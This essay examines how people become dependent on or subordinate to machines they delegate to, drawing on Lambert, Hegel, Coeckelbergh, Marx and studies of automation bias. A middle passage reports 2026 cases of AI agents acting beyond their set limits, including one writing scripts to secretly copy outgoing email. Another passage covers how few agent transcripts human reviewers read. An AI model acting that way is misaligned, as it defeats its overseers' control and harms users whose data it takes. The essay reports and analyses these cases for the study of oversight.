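# Delegating decisions to machines: how people become dependent on their own instruments, and what they should not hand over

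## Handing tasks to machines, and what makes a machine "innovating"

Delegating to a machine means giving it a task, a choice or both, while a person or an institution keeps the purpose and the responsibility. A household delegates to a thermostat, and a navy to a vehicle that searches the seabed for mines. People delegate because the machine is faster or cheaper than they are, or because the work is dangerous, and they usually gain by it. Philosophers have long worried that people who hand over enough of their work may become unable to do without their instruments, or may end up spending their days acting on the instruments' output. How serious this worry is depends a good deal on what people hand over and to what sort of machine.

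The most limited form of delegation hands over only the execution of a task. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi called this closed delegation, in which the person specifies the action completely and expects the machine only to carry it out. In open delegation, the person specifies a result and lets the machine decide how to achieve it, and sometimes when to act. A driver who enters a destination and lets the navigation system choose the route has delegated openly. Falcone and Castelfranchi thought open delegation unavoidable, because the person often lacks the local, up-to-date knowledge needed to specify a task fully. They also noted that the better an agent is at solving problems for itself, the less passively it obeys and the more likely its solution is to differ from what the person expected.

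Choosing a purpose goes beyond choosing the means. If the navigation system also picked the destination, the driver would give up decision authority, which delegation, as defined above, never includes. Decision authority is the recognised and usable power to settle what will be done, including the power to refuse or stop. Pope Francis drew a similar line in his speech to the G7 leaders in June 2024. According to the text published by the Vatican (2024), he said that a knife stays under the control of whoever holds it, whereas artificial intelligence can make choices independently of the person to reach the goal that the person intended.

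Means and purpose are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because a large decision rests on many small ones. For *Automation in Human-Machine Networks*, Følstad, Engen and colleagues (2017) interviewed researchers who were designing decision support for air traffic control. These researchers wanted to automate the smaller decisions so that controllers could attend to the larger ones. But one of them also described how, in a chain of controllers, a choice that looks good early on can force worse choices on those further down. Automating the smaller decisions can therefore narrow the options controllers have when they make the larger ones.

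Writers disagree about how much a person transfers when delegating. For Gibert, in *Humans and artificial intelligence face-to-face* (2018), delegating means conferring a power to decide, so merely giving an instruction does not count. A chief executive, for example, delegates to a member of staff who then acts under the executive's responsibility. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, include the transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) is closer to the definition used here, with a principal who transfers a bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act but retains the authority recorded in the mandate. Falcone and Castelfranchi pointed out that a person who delegates a task may keep the job of checking it, give that job to a third party or to the machine doing the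 task, or drop the checking altogether.

### The coin and the machine that outgrows its list

Dominique Lambert, a professor at the University of Namur in Belgium, built his account of machines around this question of what people still check and control. His study opens *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person*, a working paper that the Catholic Caritas in Veritate Foundation published in Geneva. Lambert's university and the Catholic Church in the European Union's *Robotization of life* (2019) both date the volume to 2017. Lambert's notes refer to a magazine issue of June 2017, so the volume cannot have been finished before about the middle of that year.

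The occasion was the United Nations debate in Geneva over lethal autonomous weapons, in which the Holy See had taken part since 2014. Delegates were asking for "meaningful" human control of these weapons but had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was. In their editorial, Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi of the Holy See's mission took the many rival classifications as a sign that nobody had clearly defined "autonomy", and they hoped that a detailed definition would give the debate a common basis. Lambert follows the definition with an ethical case. Among other things, he warns that people can lose power to machines through fascination with their performance, and he calls for a ban on innovating weapons. He does not object to autonomy as such, and gives the example of an aircraft that takes over the controls when its pilots have collapsed as a point in its favour.

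In *The Humanization of Robots*, Lambert defines a robot as having sensors, processors and effectors (the parts that act on the surroundings) and working at least partly without a person. Programs that gather information from networks and act on it, such as those that trade on financial markets, count as electronic robots. He then classifies machines by how predictable their behavior is.

An automatic system acts without supervision, and people can specify and predict its every response. The mechanism that holds an underwater vehicle at a set depth is of this kind: too deep, and it pushes up. An autonomous system leaves some room for surprise. Lambert explains how much with a coin. Everyone knows that a coin will land on heads or tails, and nobody knows which side the next throw will bring. In the same way a designer may know everything that a machine could do, and even how probable each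 action is, without knowing what it will do in a particular spot. With an innovating machine the designer loses the list as well. (The English translation has "innovative", which sounds like praise. Lambert means only that the machine produces behaviour nobody put there, and he denies that this amounts to creating in the human sense.)

Let *B* be the set of everything a machine can do, and *s* the situation it meets. A machine is automatic if people know a rule that assigns one action to each *s*. It is autonomous if they know *B*, and perhaps a probability for each action in it, but not which action a given *s* will produce. It is innovating if they do not know *B*. The step from autonomous to innovating is larger than it looks, because people cannot assign a probability to an action they have not thought of. A navy can decide whether to tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance that its vehicle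 surfaces in a shipping lane, but only because someone has thought of that possibility.

Lambert describes two ways a machine can go beyond its list. A self-learning machine finds correlations in data, forms new categories from them and uses these to guide its later actions. A self-programmable machine changes its own code, for instance through a genetic algorithm, which randomly alters a program and keeps the versions that do best on some measure. A person can still supervise either kind by choosing the data and directing the learning. At one point Lambert calls all self-learning and self-programmable machines innovating, but his formal definition, a few pages later, covers only those whose programming or learning no human supervises. The narrower definition is better, because the broader one would also include spam filters.

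### Four processes and three positions

The formal definition is based on four processes in which a person may or may not take part: programming the machine, piloting it (controlling its movements and actions), supervising the piloting when the machine pilots itself, and directing its learning, if it learns. Lambert combines these with three positions already common in the debate. A person "in the loop" keeps full and permanent control, a person "on the loop" watches and can step in, and a person "out of the loop" has left the machine to run itself.

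| Position of the person | Programming | Piloting | Supervision of piloting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On the loop | Yes or no | No | Yes | Yes or no |
| Out of the loop | Yes or no | No | No | Yes or no |

"Yes" means the person takes part in the process. For a machine that can learn, there are nine arrangements, one in the top row and four in each of the other two. Lambert sorts them into four types.

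A controlled machine, in the top row, has a person in charge of everything; most aerial drones were of this type when Lambert wrote. A supervised machine pilots itself, but a person can still intervene. Supervision is strong if people also control the programming and learning, and weak if they can only intervene in the operation. In this part of the scheme, a machine is autonomous if nobody can intervene in its piloting. Lambert calls it weakly autonomous if people still control its programming and learning, and strongly autonomous if they do not. A machine is innovating if its programming or learning is outside human supervision, whether or not someone can still intervene in its piloting, so this type overlaps with both the supervised and autonomous types.

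| | People control programming and learning | Programming or learning escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| A person pilots | Controlled | No place in Lambert's table |
| A person can intervene | Strongly supervised | Weakly supervised, and innovating |
| Nobody can intervene | Weakly autonomous | Strongly autonomous, and innovating |

Six of the nine arrangements are innovating. The weakly supervised one is probably the most consequential, because having an operator and a stop button makes the machine look reassuring. But Lambert argues that "meaningful" control requires at least strong supervision, since an operator who can interrupt a machine without knowing what it might do may still be surprised by it.

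An imaginary mine-hunting vehicle can pass through all of the types without changing its job. When controlled, it trails a cable and an operator on the ship steers it by camera and sonar. Under strong supervision, it steers itself along search lines while the operator follows its position over an acoustic link and can call it back. Engineers ashore have trained its sonar software on images they selected, and the software does not change at sea. The vehicle becomes weakly autonomous when the navy sends it beyond the reach of the link for ten hours, within an area marked on a chart. The engineers know that at each suspicious echo it will circle, mark the spot, move on or surface, and they know the rough odds of each. As with a coin toss, they cannot predict the result on a particular occasion.

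Suppose finally that the software goes on training itself during the mission and replaces its search rules whenever new ones find more mines per hour. It may detect that mines are more densely laid outside the box. It may also stop circling objects that a diver would have wanted to see. The vehicle is weakly supervised if the link works and strongly autonomous if the link is down, but it is innovating in both cases. Its only assigned task is still to find mines. Lambert warns that such a machine may at some point perform "unforeseen actions", leave the area set for it, and so contradict the objectives of the authority that sent it out.

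The example also shows two weaknesses in the classification. The table has no row for a vehicle that an operator steers by hand using a sonar display whose software retrains itself, although the operator's choices would depend on something that nobody controls. The word "autonomous" also has two meanings. In the comparison with the coin, it means that people cannot predict the particular action, while among the four types it means that people cannot intervene. A vehicle that runs a fixed course with no link to the ship is perfectly predictable but counts as weakly autonomous.

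### Where present AI agents fall

The AI agents of the last few years are a harder test of the scheme. These are programs, built on large language models, that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They fit Lambert's description of electronic robots well. Their developers choose the training data, what to reward during training and when to stop it. In most products, the model's parameters then stay fixed while customers use it. Someone who reads only the "programming" and "learning" columns would therefore answer yes to both. An agent whose user watches and can interrupt it would be strongly supervised, an agent left to run overnight would be weakly autonomous, and neither would be innovating.

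That answer is hard to accept, because the developers cannot write down *B*. Training produces a vast number of parameters, and the developers cannot tell from these what the agent will do in circumstances they have not tried. Tomašev and colleagues describe one source of this problem. Designers may give a system an incomplete objective, and the system may then score well by exploiting a loophole that defeats what they wanted. In such a case, people direct the learning from start to finish but do not foresee the behaviour.

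Lambert argues that when people lose control of a machine's programming or learning, they immediately lose their knowledge of its possible behaviours, and this seems right. His scheme also depends on the converse, that people who keep control of the learning keep the knowledge. That was a reasonable assumption about a machine whose rules engineers had written by hand, but it is false for AI agents, because people can control an agent's learning without knowing how it might behave. One therefore has to decide whether lost control or lost knowledge makes a machine innovating. Lost knowledge is the better criterion, because Lambert feared unforeseen action, and lost control of the learning mattered to him as a cause of it. By that criterion, present agents are innovating machines, even though they meet only half of his definition.

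A list of an agent's possible behaviours helps the person responsible only if it describes them in terms that matter to the purpose, such as "leaves the box" or "deletes the records". Nobody has such a list. A language model's possible outputs do form a closed set, like the two faces of the coin but much larger, because the model produces text from a finite vocabulary, up to some maximum length. But a list of those outputs would contain every harmless email and every harmful one without marking which was which.

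Another difficulty is the phrase "human agent", which Lambert uses as though a single person or authority supervised the machine. With a commercial AI agent, the developer controls the training, a second company may have connected the agent to its own systems, and a customer gives it the task and can stop it. For the customer, the agent is weakly supervised at best, because the customer has no say in how it learned, but the developer might call it strongly supervised. Armies that buy their software from contractors are in a similar position.

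The scheme also considers machines one at a time. Lambert (2022) recognised this problem himself in *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité*, warning that many machines reacting to one another could produce collective behaviour that nobody foresaw, with feedback loops that amplify small disturbances. A swarm could surprise its owners even if they understood each vehicle in it. Software agents can also delegate their tasks to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe chains of delegation in which small misunderstandings pass from one agent to the next because none of them stops to question the request.

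People who cannot list an agent's behaviours can still limit what it can reach. Lambert distinguished two forms of indirect supervision, and this distinction holds up better than his table. People can write the program so that it defines every possible action, or they can fence the area of operation from outside and arrange for the machine to stop or return. The first is not possible for AI agents for now, and engineers are working on the second. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) finds it easier to constrain an agent's access to resources than to constrain everything it might do. It sets out permissions that expire at a given time, apply only under stated conditions, need several people's approval or allow onward delegation only to a fixed depth. Like the box on the chart, these permissions let people know what an agent may do even when they do not know what it can do. In his 2022 essay, Lambert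 calls for something similar for weapons, where the machine may depart from what its operator prescribed but only within constraints that come from political and military intentions.

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic several times acted outside the limits people had set for them, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and Stanciuc's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (2026), which reports on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Lambert had warned that such machines would act in unforeseen ways beyond their limits and would thereby contradict their objectives. The first part of the warning came true almost exactly, though the limits applied to computer networks rather than geography. The second part is less clear. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI described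 its agents' actions in the best-known case as unintended and as a by-product of their attempts to solve the task it had given them. If so, the agents pursued the right goal but exceeded their limits in doing so, which is a failure in the choice of means. Lambert would probably reply, reasonably, that the limits are part of the objective, since a navy that wants a vehicle to find the mines in one area also wants it to stay in that area.

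The evidence about the cause goes beyond Lambert's account. The companies had themselves directed the training of these systems. When OpenAI later found that an agent had written scripts for secretly copying outgoing email, which it never ran, the company suspected that its own training against a certain kind of attack was the cause, but said it was uncertain. After another incident, Anthropic said that it was changing its training to "reduce the likelihood" of further misbehavior. That is a sensible aim, but it is also an admission that the developer can make misbehavior less likely without being able to rule it out. Strong supervision may still be necessary, as Lambert held, but it does not provide the knowledge he expected from it.

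The Associated Press notes that critics in the industry attribute many of the incidents to lapses in the companies' own security. If they are right, the incidents are better evidence of weak security than of unpredictable machines. Both explanations can be true, though, because weak security is tested only when something tries to get past it, and nobody had instructed these agents to try. The incidents are a poor guide to how often agents do this, since they became public because something had gone wrong, and nobody has published a count of the uneventful runs for comparison.

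## The argument that a master comes to depend on the servant

The fear that people will end up serving their own instruments is older than computing. Philosophers often explain it with a story about a *Herr* and his *Knecht*, from a few dense pages of *The Phenomenology of Mind*, which the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel published in 1807. English writers often call the two master and slave. "Master and servant" may be closer, although this servant has no rights and no contract, according to a post on the Cambridge University Press blog.

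Hegel starts from the claim that people can be certain they are free only if someone else acknowledges them as free, which he calls recognition. He imagines a meeting between two people who have never had it. Each wants recognition from the other, and each risks his life in a fight to prove that he cares about more than staying alive. If one of them dies, the survivor still lacks recognition, because a dead person cannot give it. In Hegel's story, the fight instead ends when one of them realises that his life matters to him, gives in, and becomes the servant.

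The master now puts the servant between himself and the world. Things take work before people can use them. A field, for example, yields bread only after ploughing, reaping and grinding. The servant does this work and the master enjoys the bread, so the master depends on the servant even though he seems completely independent. Hegel also calls the acknowledgement the master gets "one-sided and unequal", because it comes from a man he does not regard as an equal.

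The master's satisfaction lasts only as long as the thing he consumes. The servant has to hold back his own appetite while he works, and his work gives the thing a lasting shape. He can see his own activity in that shape, and so he discovers that he has a "mind of his own". *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI in teaching and research, describes this as self-teaching, in which the servant comes to know and master a world of objects.

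Hegel argues that work frees the servant only if he has also been through the fear of death and the discipline of service. Without the fear, shaping things gives him only "a piece of cleverness", which makes him a master within a limited range.

### How much of the story fits a machine

That condition matters once a machine takes the servant's place. As far as anyone knows, a program that gets better at its job has not feared for its life, so by Hegel's standard it acquires only the cleverness. His account of the servant's liberation therefore doesn't support the idea that machines will rule their makers. His account of the master's dependence seems to apply better to machines, because it requires only that the servant work.

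Even so, the part of the argument about recognition has to be dropped when the servant is a machine. People buy a dishwasher to get clean plates and do not expect it to respect them. Joe Saunders's *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025) makes a similar point about human masters, drawing on Frantz Fanon, who observed that colonial masters laughed at the slave's consciousness and wanted only his work. Such masters have not failed by their own standards. Saunders also takes up a suggestion by the Hegel scholar Allen Wood that masters can get all the recognition they need from one another. Owners of machines can likewise get recognition from the people they live among.

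Gertz argues against this conclusion in *The Master/iSlave Dialectic*, claiming that a technological object can play the part of Hegel's "other". He points to soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. This behaviour is good evidence that people can treat a machine as though it were somebody, but Hegel's recognition has to be mutual, and the behaviour doesn't show that the machine acknowledges the soldiers in return.

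The master's reliance on the servant's work remains, but it is unclear how far this makes him dependent. Saunders distinguishes two senses of "depends". Someone who throws litter into Saunders's garden depends on him in the sense that there has to be a garden to throw it into, but this would not trouble the litterer. In the same weak sense, a master depends on a servant because nobody can be a master without one. A master who relies on a servant for his food depends on him more substantially. Saunders doubts even this in a footnote, where he wonders whether the master could perhaps do the work himself and simply prefers not to.

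This doubt exposes a gap in the argument, because Hegel never says that the master forgets how to work. The master is dependent only once he can no longer do the work himself, or can no longer do without the servant except at serious loss. Applied to machines, the argument must therefore also show that people lose abilities, or never acquire them, when a machine does the work. The New Atlantis' *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of a book by the technology writer Nicholas Carr, retells two plane crashes that he used to make this case. Finding out whether the loss is general, and how large it is, requires measurement.

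Scholars also disagree about whether Hegel's point was that the master becomes dependent. Stephen Cunniff, in an abstract for the *European Journal of Philosophy*, calls that reading "textually ungrounded". In his view, the master wants unlimited power and finds it in complete control over what Aristotle called a living tool. Mastery then becomes the master's highest aim, and, like King Midas, he gives absolute value to a possession he regards as a mere means. According to the Cambridge University Press post, other scholars deny that the chapter concerns social practices at all, and some take master and servant to be two faculties of a single mind.

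Quoting Hegel therefore doesn't settle a question about automation, because one still has to check whether the particular machine and its users fit the pattern he describes. Cunniff's version may fit some cases better than the usual one. A company is much like Midas, for example, if it automates because it wants to be an automated company and no longer asks what the automation is for.

Saunders concludes that the master's main wrong is dominating another person, and that this would be wrong even if it suited him perfectly. If a machine cannot be wronged, this objection does not apply to owning one. That leaves the claim that mastery defeats itself, which Saunders thinks holds only for masters who want complete independence or recognition from an equal. Few people who automate something want either, so the case against relying on machines has to rest on some harm to people, whether users or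 others the machine affects.

### Coeckelbergh's unhappy masters

In *The tragedy of the master* (2015), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh argues that people remain the masters of their machines, but that being a master threatens to make them vulnerable, alienated and themselves automated. He thinks this is the main problem, rather than the enslavement by robots and AI that people have long warned about. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) gives a recent version of that warning, in which people become "happy slaves" of a vastly intelligent system that relieves them of tiring decisions about dinner, jobs, partners and votes.

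The vulnerability comes most directly from Hegel. If a machine stands between people and what they live on, they are exposed to whatever can go wrong with the machine. Coeckelbergh explains alienation through his view of work as mixing one's labour with nature. On this view, masters who delegate a whole action to a machine distance themselves from the material world. They may still have to keep the machine running. He counts repairing it as work in this sense, because a repairer handles the machine and needs practical know-how, but he does not count monitoring or supervising it.

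The distance varies with how much people hand over. A surgeon who operates through a robot still performs the operation to an important degree. People who explore another planet with a remotely operated robot may even come closer to something they could not otherwise have touched. Coeckelbergh thinks they may still feel some alienation, however, and that they depend heavily on the technology.

Coeckelbergh's argument divides machines differently from Lambert's classification. An operator who steers a mine-hunting vehicle by camera is still working in Coeckelbergh's sense, or close to it. Under strong supervision, the operator mostly watches. Lambert would be satisfied with this, but Coeckelbergh would see an idle master. Both can be right, because control of a task and engagement in it are different goods, and an institution may secure one while giving up the other.

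However, his definition of work is too narrow to support the whole complaint. Judges and accountants did not mix their labour with nature before computers, and air traffic controllers have always watched and directed. If their work has become worse, it must have done so by some other standard, such as how well they understand what they approve. The definition suits farming, surgery and carpentry, where handling the material is a large part of knowing it.

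The word "automated" has no obvious counterpart in Hegel, whose master is idle but not mechanical. It seems to fit people who deal with one another through automatic systems, which Coeckelbergh had called "the automation of the social" in lectures. For example, someone might send a ready-made birthday greeting when software prompts them and receive a ready-made reply, though nobody has ordered them to send it. Whether this counts as a tragedy depends on how much of a person's life it takes up.

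Coeckelbergh goes on to question his own argument. He has doubts about the talk of slavery and objects to what it assumes about people and technology. He also finds that the discussion leads back to relations between human beings, particularly power and unemployment. A writer who calls humanity as a whole the "master" of a machine hides these relations, because only some people control it. In a warehouse where software directs staff to the next shelf, the company owns the software, a supplier maintains it, the staff walk where it sends them, and customers get their parcels sooner.

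Edmund Byrne said much the same during Jimmy Carter's presidency, writing in *Technology and Human Existence* that for most people on the planet, "they" and not "we" make the decisions about technology and reap the greatest benefits. He thought most serious studies treated the control of technology as largely a matter of controlling corporations. An industrialist may feel that a vast factory extends his own powers, as Byrne felt about his hammer, but the workers on the production line have no reason to feel the same.

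In her 2010 essay "Robots Should Be Slaves", the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that because people design, buy and sell robots and determine their goals, they should treat robots as tools they own, not as companions or moral equals. She worried that anyone who treats a robot as a person will take care and attention away from actual people, and may let the robot's makers and owners escape responsibility for what it does.

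*Beyond the Command* (2021), a feminist study of the design of social machines, forcefully makes an objection that applies to Bryson's title. It argues that designers who make a machine totally subservient bring in the history of slavery and colonialism and present the relation between master and slave as legitimate. Its example is Amazon's voice assistant, which complied with any request, even an aggressive one. This is a good reason not to build a polite female voice that puts up with insults. But the objection does not apply to owning a forklift, and Bryson could replace "slaves" with "tools" throughout without changing her claim.

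I think most readers will agree that Bryson is right to say a machine's owner should answer for it. But people can easily become dependent on something they own, and many users do not own the machine they use. A hospital that rents a diagnostic program can lose it when the contract ends, and its doctors have had no say in what the program is for.

### Butler, Marx, Anders and Wiener

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people has destroyed its machines after reading a treatise that warned against them. According to the treatise, many people already spend their lives tending machines. In a passage that Byrne quotes, it says that suddenly losing steam power would have the same effect as doubling the population without adding any food. The treatise recommends accepting the suffering of giving up machines now, because otherwise humans will eventually rank at least as far below machines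 as animals rank below humans.

The estimate was reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Byrne compares Butler with the American designer Buckminster Fuller, who liked to tell audiences that half of humanity would be dead within two weeks if all the machines went into the ocean. Fuller used nearly the same fact as Butler to praise machines. That fact shows that people need machines, but it does not show whether people serve machines or machines serve people.

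In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx wrote about workers who had never been masters. He argued that a craftsman uses a tool, while in a factory the machine uses the worker. It sets the pace and order of the worker's movements, and the worker becomes its living appendage. Marx blamed this on how capital used machinery, which he thought would shorten working hours by itself but lengthened them in the service of capital. Factory workers keep to the machine's pace because the owner has made their livelihood depend on it. According to the Cambridge University Press post, it was later Marxists who made the reversal of master and servant a central message of Hegel's book.

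The postwar German philosopher Günther Anders traced the motive for handing decisions to machines to what he called Promethean shame, people's feeling of inferiority to things they have made that are faster and more reliable than they are. *Intelligence artificielle, délégation de tâches et dégradation des facultés humaines* (Lecerf, 2021) retells an anecdote Anders used about an American general who resigned after the output of an "electric brain" had called his decision into question and his superiors had publicly disowned him. Anders saw distrust of the merely human brain as the main reason for handing such decisions over. He objected that nobody could then picture how the machine had decided or answer for the result. His objection does not depend on the general having been right and the machine wrong, which the anecdote does not show.

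Critics told Anders that modern people are proud of their machines, or at least not ashamed of them. He replied that only the few experts who build the machines are proud, and that everyone else hides their shame. Lecerf adds that fascination is one way they hide it. A theory that counts the absence of shame as a sign of hidden shame is hard to refute, but the fascination is real, and Lambert feared it too. Lecerf also describes a loop that doesn't require shame: people delegate because they perform worse than the machine, then get less practice and perform even worse, which gives them more reason to delegate.

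Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, feared that an obedient machine could do what people asked and not what they meant. He illustrated the danger with the story of the monkey's paw, a charm that grants wishes. A couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive the sum as compensation for the death of their son. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener warned that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He also thought that slave owners contradict themselves by wanting a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, since nobody can be completely both.

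The couple in that story have not lost any skill and could have lived without the charm, but they cannot stop what they have started. Butler's people, by contrast, could starve without their machines even if every machine did exactly what its owner wished.

### Needing a tool and obeying it

These two troubles are worth separating, because there is a powerful objection to treating the first as a loss of mastery, which is that humans have always depended on tools. The German philosopher Arnold Gehlen described humans as deficient beings who lack fur, claws and reliable instincts, and who survive by compensating with technology and institutions. The French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan traced how upright posture, the free hand, the tool and speech developed together, and how people have since come to store in tools and records what other animals keep in their bodies. Byrne reports a similar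 view among anthropologists, that toolmaking was a precondition for the physical development of reason, not merely a result of it.

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes the address of a museum in a notebook he always carries. Inga, who is healthy, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he uses it as Inga uses her memory. If so, calling Otto the servant of his notebook is as odd as calling Inga the servant of her memory.

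The objection removes the starting point of the old story, because there never was a self-sufficient human who later became dependent. Nobody can therefore measure a machine's harm by the distance from that condition. One could answer, with Byrne, that toolmaking may resemble a rocket's gantry, which is necessary for the launch and irrelevant afterwards, so we can infer little from the role of tools in evolution about what fully evolved humans need. This answer helps only a little, because Byrne himself opens with people who stay alive through dialysis, and they plainly need their machine. It would be perverse to call them its slaves, since the machine lets them do other things with their lives.

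Hegel might well agree with the objectors. Saunders quotes Robert Stern, a leading commentator, who reads the passage as an attack on any view of freedom that treats other people as a threat to it. On that reading, the master's mistake was to want complete independence, and relying on others is an ordinary part of being free. So dependence alone doesn't show who is in charge. It is still a risk, because a supply can fail, and whoever controls it can charge for it or cut it off.

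Subordination is a different condition, in which the machine's output determines what people do and they cannot effectively refuse it. Otto can cross out an address in his notebook that he thinks is wrong. If a stranger rewrote the notebook every night and Otto had to go to whatever address it listed, he would need it no more than before, but he would be much worse off. Three testable signs help show when a person or an institution has become subordinate.

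The most important sign of dependence is that people cannot effectively refuse the machine's output. Testing for this means looking at cases where people thought the output was wrong and finding out whether they acted on their own judgement, whether that changed the result, and what consequences they faced. The overall rate of agreement is nearly useless for this test, because staff who accept 98 percent of a program's recommendations may be unable to refuse them, or the program may be right 98 percent of the time.

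Another sign is that an institution cannot give the machine up. It can ask how long it would take to return to its earlier method or change suppliers, and whether it could bear the loss in the meantime. It can check the answer by switching the machine off for a day. This sign alone shows only dependence, but if people also cannot refuse the machine's decisions, they have no way to escape them.

The remaining mark, that people reshape their purposes to fit the machine, is the hardest to apply, because good tools also change what people want. Nobody wanted to map Jupiter's moons before there were telescopes. The change is suspicious when people narrow an aim to what the machine can process and would not defend doing so if asked. An example is a school that wanted pupils to argue well and now wants essays that the marking software scores highly. Lecerf gives a more literal example, Elon Musk's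 company Neuralink, which aims to connect brains to computers so that people can keep up with the machines' speed.

People depend on writing about as much as they could depend on any instrument, but it has subordinated hardly anyone by itself. Plato's Socrates complained that writing would weaken memory, and he was probably right. No modern state could do without it. It has also changed people's purposes, since offices tend to care about what they can put in a file. Yet readers can disagree with a text, annotate it or throw it away, and when a written rule does bind them, it is because other people enforce it.

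The electric grid is similar to writing, except that a supplier can cut it off. Hospitals, water pumps and telephones need it, and a city could not survive giving it up. It has shaped people's habits more than their purposes. Households decide how to use the power they receive, so the grid does not determine what they do. They cannot refuse a blackout, but a blackout only removes options and does not choose among those that are left. Byrne recalled how the OPEC oil embargo showed people in rich countries how much they depended on petroleum. If a supplier starts to attach conditions to delivery, customers may become subordinate to the supplier, though not to the grid itself.

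Suppose a benefits office buys software that is sold as advice on claims, but its managers, wanting consistency, require officials to sign whatever it recommends. The office hardly depends on the software, since it arrived only last spring, everyone still knows how to assess a claim, and the old forms are in a cupboard. Yet the officials are fully subordinate to it, because they can do nothing about a recommendation they see is mistaken.

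This case shows that subordination can come before dependence, the reverse of the order in Hegel's story. It also shows that subordination can differ between levels of an institution. The officials cannot refuse, but the managers can abolish the rule with a memorandum, so at this stage the officials are obeying the managers through the machine, much as Marx's factory hands obeyed the owner. In time the other marks may appear. Officials may stop asking claimants about anything the software has no field for, and those who know how to assess a claim will retire. The managers may then have nobody left to give the decision back to. Pressure from competitors can also prevent an institution from taking a decision back from a machine.

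People sometimes have good reason to give up the right to refuse a machine's decisions. Since the nineteenth century, railways have used interlocking, a mechanism that prevents a signaller from setting two trains on conflicting routes. The signaller cannot overrule it, however sure he is that the line is clear. This is not servitude, because interlocking is an automatic system in Lambert's sense, so the railway knew exactly which decisions it was giving up and agreed to them in advance. Nobody can do this with an innovating machine, because accepting its output in advance means agreeing to decisions that no one has thought of yet. The right to refuse therefore matters most with the least predictable machines.

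## How people come to defer to a machine's judgement

People can stop refusing a machine's output even when they still have the right to refuse it. Lambert counts this among the dangers of innovating machines and calls it a "loss of power through fascination". He thinks the speed of such machines and the amount of information they process can dazzle people until they leave the decisions to the machines, and the work continues without anyone choosing its purpose.

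Fascination also makes people forget what the programmers assumed. Lambert's example is risk-assessment software that neglects very rare, catastrophic events. The analyst who left those events out knows that a low score does not cover them, but someone who has read the scores every morning for three years has probably forgotten this or was never told. Lambert's other example, high-frequency trading, supports his point less well, because a firm may automate its trading to avoid losing money to faster competitors, whatever its traders feel about the machine.

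According to Lambert, a machine may advise a political or military authority, but the authority must never be obliged to follow its advice. This rule is sensible, but if people always follow the advice, it has the same effect as an order, and this can happen without anyone deciding that it should.

### How checking falls away

As software improves, checking its decisions becomes less rewarding, although each remaining error hurts the claimant as much as before. Suppose officials in the benefits office described earlier are free to overrule the software, and it gets 2 percent of claims wrong. An official who needs five minutes to check a claim will read fifty claims, on average, for each wrong one. If she recognises four out of five errors, she spends a little over five hours checking for each one she catches. When the software got 10 percent of claims wrong, she spent about one hour.

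Someone who uses software to assess claims will probably start to check fewer of them herself, and her manager, who has a queue to clear, may be pleased. Skipping a check rarely feels like a mistake, because she seldom hears about the errors she didn't look for. Disagreeing with the software also becomes harder. She can accept its answer by pressing a key, but has to write down her reasons for rejecting it. Her colleagues will blame the software if she accepts a wrong answer, but will blame her if she rejects a right one.

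An official can come to defer to software without being impressed by it, and may even dislike it. An office can look for this pattern by measuring how many claims staff open and how long their checks take, and by finding out whether they must explain a refusal but not an acceptance. Officials who have lost the ability to assess a claim will also defer, but the pattern can appear while everyone is still competent.

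Checks can also become rare because there is too much to check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI companies have published about how people review the agents that work inside them. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of these. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. These figures cover dedicated safety review on one internal platform and leave out engineers reading the code they asked for. But Anthropic has also reported that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand", so the engineers' reading may not add much.

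### Cockpits, clinics and hard questions

Psychologists first measured this kind of deference in flight simulators. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulated cockpit where the automation sometimes failed. The pilots missed about 55 percent of the failures that the automation did not report. When it wrongly reported an engine fire, every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed a healthy engine. Most of them later remembered seeing another sign of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

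That study had no group flying without the automation. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick included such a group in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which tested 80 students on a simplified flying task. All the students had gauges that were always accurate, and half also had a computer aid that told them when to act. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those with only the gauges. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it in about 65 percent of cases. Automation bias includes both errors, missing what a machine fails to report and following the machine against other available evidence. Students in a laboratory have little to lose if they crash, but the pilots had also made both kinds of error.

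Doctors make similar errors with language models. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored about 73 percent, and the others about 85 percent. All 44 doctors had recently completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in this trial, but this doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to notice, and by the reasoning above it gives doctors less reason to look for them.

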